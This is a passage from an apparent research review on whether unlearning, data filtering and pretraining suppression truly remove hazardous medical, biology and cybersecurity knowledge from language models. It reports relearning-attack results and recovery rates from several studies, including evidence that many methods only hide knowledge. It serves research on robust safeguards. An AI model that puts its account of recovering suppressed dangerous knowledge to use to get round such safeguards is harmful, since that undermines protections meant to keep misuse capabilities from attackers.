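Maiwald and colleagues point out an apparent conflict between the studies. As model size increased, relearning took a smaller share of pretraining for medicine but a larger share for proteins. Much of this difference arises because Rathi and Radford pretrained their largest model on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, while the protein models all received the same amount of data. Even if every medical model had needed the same number of tokens to catch up, the share would have fallen about thirtyfold.

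All of these comparisons also set a higher standard for larger models, because each model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size. Someone who wants to misuse a model only needs it to reach a fixed level of ability, whether or not it matches an unfiltered model. Larger protein models gained more from the same number of steps, so they might well reach a fixed level with fewer examples. Saving compute would be harder, because a model with 3 billion weights uses about four times as much compute per token as one with 650 million, so it would have to reach that level on less than a quarter of the data.

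## The same knowledge unlearned, filtered out or suppressed in training

Circuit breaking and filtering made models about equally bad at biology questions, but circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge. Several experiments have tested whether other methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model also only hide it.

### Abilities hidden under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave some of the first evidence that fine-tuning hides abilities without deleting them. They trained small models mainly to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could keep counting "a" and add one. They call a small change like this, added on top of an old ability, a wrapper.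 When the models were fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons made them count "a" again.

Further training also removed the wrapper. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on counting "a" again, the models regained the skill within about 100 to 3,000 steps. A model that started out counting "b" took 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and did so only at the higher of two learning rates.

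Jain and colleagues then tried to delete plot twists from models that write children's stories. After one deletion method, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a model trained without twists. Thirty steps of retraining on twists raised this to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the model trained without them. By 3,000 steps the gap had closed. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each is probably based on about 16 stories. A twist is also closer to a style than to a fact, so even the model trained without twists had little to learn.

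### Facts that return without anyone supplying them

If a model improves after being retrained on the deleted content, it may have recovered knowledge it still held or learned the content again from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished between the two by retraining models on some of the deleted facts and testing them on others.

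Suppose a model has learned the step counts of the 1,000 invented lighthouses, and a developer makes it unlearn them all. An attacker then trains it on the right counts for 800. These 800 counts contain no information about the other 200, so if the model now gets the 200 right, those counts must have stayed in its weights after the unlearning.

In Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the weights afterwards carry no information about it:

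$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning. A model that has merely stopped giving the answer doesn't meet this condition.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested Llama 3 8B on facts it had learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The facts were split into five groups of 157. The model was trained to unlearn them all, then retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and raising the loss on the unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. After retraining, the unlearned model's score on the fifth group was at least 88% of the score the original model got after the same retraining. This held for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities.

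The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options already scores 25%, but most of the knowledge was still in the model. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is four-fifths of the original model's margin above chance.

Two controls support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, so the birthdays used for retraining revealed little or nothing about the rest. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays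 quickly brought it back to 83%.

Ordinary unlearning worked better on birthdays the model had learned in fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far from chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, unlearning tests that use freshly taught facts overstate how thoroughly the methods remove knowledge from pretraining.

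### Newer unlearning methods

Training on one fact can, surprisingly, bring back an unlearned fact that is independent of it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) attributes this to damage in parts of the model that many facts share. A model can stop answering "Paris" because unlearning damaged either its link between Paris and France or its general concept of a capital. In the paper's example, unlearning the capital of France also unlearned the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Retraining on other capitals would repair the shared part, so the model would answer "Paris" again.

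Their remedy is to find the patterns of internal activity common to many texts and remove them before calculating each unlearning update. What remains should be specific to the unwanted fact. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also removed the common patterns from the quantity that unlearning tries to minimise. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out WMDP questions, with each score showing the average probability of the right option as a percentage. "MLP breaking" disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to store most facts.

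| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, before and after retraining | Biology, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP breaking, common patterns removed from updates | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| The same, also removed from the objective | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

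The older methods still fail much as they did in 2024. The last row shows almost no recovery, though the held-out sets contain only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions.

Low recovery doesn't prove that the facts are gone. In the theory that Xiao and colleagues offer, the share of an unlearning change that retraining reverses is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the model's activity normally varies in the direction of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. They add that training on related facts may never restore the rarest directions, because each fact pulls a different way. A method could therefore pass the test by hiding every fact separately, a possibility that Deeb and Roger had already raised.

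The result also depends on which facts the attacker has. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports a test of an RMU variant on three groups of WMDP questions. The recovery rate for group A was 0.06 after retraining on group C, 0.42 after retraining on group B and 0.58 after retraining on both. Someone who had retrained only on group C would have concluded that the facts in group A were gone.

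Longer retraining can also recover more knowledge. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model retrained on two topics answered 3 of 60 questions about three other topics after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, which is still little recovery. A more direct test would be to teach such a model the unlearned facts themselves and see whether it learns them faster than a model that never had them.

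### Why the starting code length misleads

Code length before training, the obvious estimate of missing information, is unreliable after unlearning. Suppose a developer lowers the probability that a model assigns to the right step count for each lighthouse to one in a million, which gives a code length of about 20 bits. A model never trained on the lighthouses needs 10 bits for each, so by this measure the unlearned model is missing twice as much information.

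Suppose we now train both models on the lighthouses one at a time, counting the bits for each answer before the model trains on it. The ignorant model needs 10 bits every time, or 10,000 in total. If the unlearned model's code length falls steadily from 20 bits to almost nothing over the first 100 lighthouses, as the suppression wears off, its total is about 1,000 bits. That is a tenth of the ignorant model's total, and the difference appears only in the learning curve.

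For a list of unrelated facts, total code length is a better measure than excess description length. Excess description length doesn't help here because it is zero for the ignorant model, as it was for the phone book, and about 1,000 bits for the unlearned model.

Real experiments show the same failure. Xiao and colleagues compared two unlearned models that gave correct cybersecurity answers average probabilities of 23.6% and 23.9%. After identical retraining, those probabilities rose to 38.9% and 32.6%. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), several models scored 0% on unlearned facts, but fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions brought back some of those facts in most of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without the unwanted data, in which harmless text should ideally restore nothing. Training filtered models on Wikipedia articles follows the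 same logic.

### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

Unlearned models relearn with little training because they retain knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. By contrast, the suppressed models that Glarou and Jaggi trained resisted far more training than filtered models trained without the same documents.

A classifier ranked the pretraining documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents until they had cut 20% of the corpus. They kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step of gradient ascent on a batch of this text, which changes the weights to make the text less probable. This added about 2% to the computation.

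The paper compares suppression with filtering alone and with filtering followed by RMU, with RMU given as much medical text as suppression had used. It tunes the attacker's learning rate separately for each model, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap. The bits in the next table measure how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one, assuming that the paper gives its losses in nats, as is usual.

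| Model size (weights) | Treatment | Extra bits per PubMed token at the start | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Filtering | 0.3 | 120,000 |
| 521 million | Filtering, then RMU | 4.7 | 160,000 |
| 521 million | Filtering with suppression | 16.0 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | Filtering | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| 1.03 billion | Filtering, then RMU | 5.8 | 150,000 |
| 1.03 billion | Filtering with suppression | 11.6 | 2,090,000 |

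At 113 and 224 million weights, suppression multiplied the tokens needed by only three and four.

Suppression did little damage to other knowledge. At 1.03 billion weights, it raised the loss on ordinary web text by about 0.04 bits per token compared with filtering alone. The effect on biology was larger. With suppression, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.85 bits per token higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.63 higher after filtering alone.

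The twentyfold gap at the largest size is a rough estimate because the filtered model caught up in only two or three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, while the suppressed one took about 51. If the filtered model had needed one more step, the ratio would have been about 15. Each figure averages three fine-tuning runs, but the researchers pretrained each model only once.

### Whether this refutes the claim

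These results rule out any version of the claim in which the amount of withheld text alone sets the price of relearning.

Counting missing information from the starting losses does not make the claim hold. At the largest size, the suppressed model began with 38 times as many extra bits per token as the filtered one and needed 20 times as many tokens, which looks like a reasonable fit. But the RMU model began with 19 times as many extra bits and needed only 1.5 times as many tokens. The starting code length fails here for the same reason it did with the lighthouses.

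A better defence is that suppression worked against what the model had learned from stray medical sentences that document filtering missed. This may explain a factor of two, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 20, because token filtering removes many of those sentences too, and at 1.03 billion weights it only about doubled the tokens needed to catch up.

In one sense, the suppressed model may be missing less than a filtered one. A student who gets every true-or-false question wrong must know the answers, and anyone who notices can reverse them. Suppression likewise used the medical documents to choose which predictions to make unlikely, so the weights may carry information about those documents that a filtered model never received, though nobody has tried to extract it.

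### Wrong predictions or weights that are hard to train

Suppression could slow relearning by teaching the model wrong predictions that fine-tuning must first undo. It could also leave the weights in a state that makes medicine hard to learn, whatever the model predicts at the start.

The suppressed models made confident mistakes. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary, would need 15.6 bits per token. At 521 million weights, the suppressed model needed 16 bits per token *more* than the unfiltered model, so it did worse than guessing evenly. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a version of gradient ascent that stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below that of an even guess. This version gave a poorer trade-off between resistance and general ability than the full version, which suggests that pushing predictions below chance helps.

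But a larger initial deficit didn't reliably make a model more resistant to relearning. An optimiser keeps running averages of past updates, and the researchers tested whether suppression and ordinary training should share them. In one pair of models with 113 million weights, sharing raised the initial deficit on PubMed from 1.1 to 20 bits per token. The model with the larger deficit needed 1.79 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, slightly less than the 1.93 times needed by the other model in the pair. Nearly all its extra loss vanished within the first few steps. The same thing happened in two other pairs, though the researchers ran each attack only once.

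The learning curves support the same conclusion. After RMU, medical loss fell steeply and soon approached the curve for filtering alone. After suppression, it fell gradually and stayed above the filtering curve even when Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. If bad initial predictions had been the only obstacle, the curves should have met soon after fine-tuning corrected those predictions.

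Medical exam questions allow a closer comparison, because at 521 million weights the RMU and suppressed models started out almost equally bad at them. In both, correct answers took 7.7 more bits per token than in the unfiltered model. The RMU model caught up on PubMed text after training on 160,000 tokens, and its deficit on the exam questions was then 2.4 bits per token. The suppressed model needed ten times as much text to catch up on PubMed, and its exam deficit was still 3.3 bits.

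The evidence therefore suggests that the main cause is weights that are harder to train, and that wrong predictions contribute less. In the formula $\text{cost} \approx B \times c$, suppression seems mainly to have raised $c$, the training needed per missing bit. Glarou and Jaggi do not settle on a cause.

If Sondej and Yang's account of shared damage applies here, the 50 ordinary training steps after each suppression step would repair any harm to abilities that general text also uses. The harm left at the end of pretraining would be the kind that ordinary training doesn't fix, and medical fine-tuning might be slow to fix it too. This would explain why gradient ascent on the same documents *after* pretraining added almost no resistance, with relearning taking 1.06 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

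Researchers could test whether suppression impairs a model's ability to learn medicine by teaching the suppressed and filtered models about a made-up disease. Neither model would have seen its symptoms before, and no suppression step would have targeted them. If the suppressed model learned the symptoms more slowly, the cause would have to be how it learns medicine, since both models would be missing the same facts.

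The distinction matters to anyone relying on suppression, because an attacker can't make up for a missing fact by changing the training method, but may find a more efficient way to train weights that resist change. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had altered to resist harmful fine-tuning. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates and warm-up schedules, but they didn't try every kind of attack.
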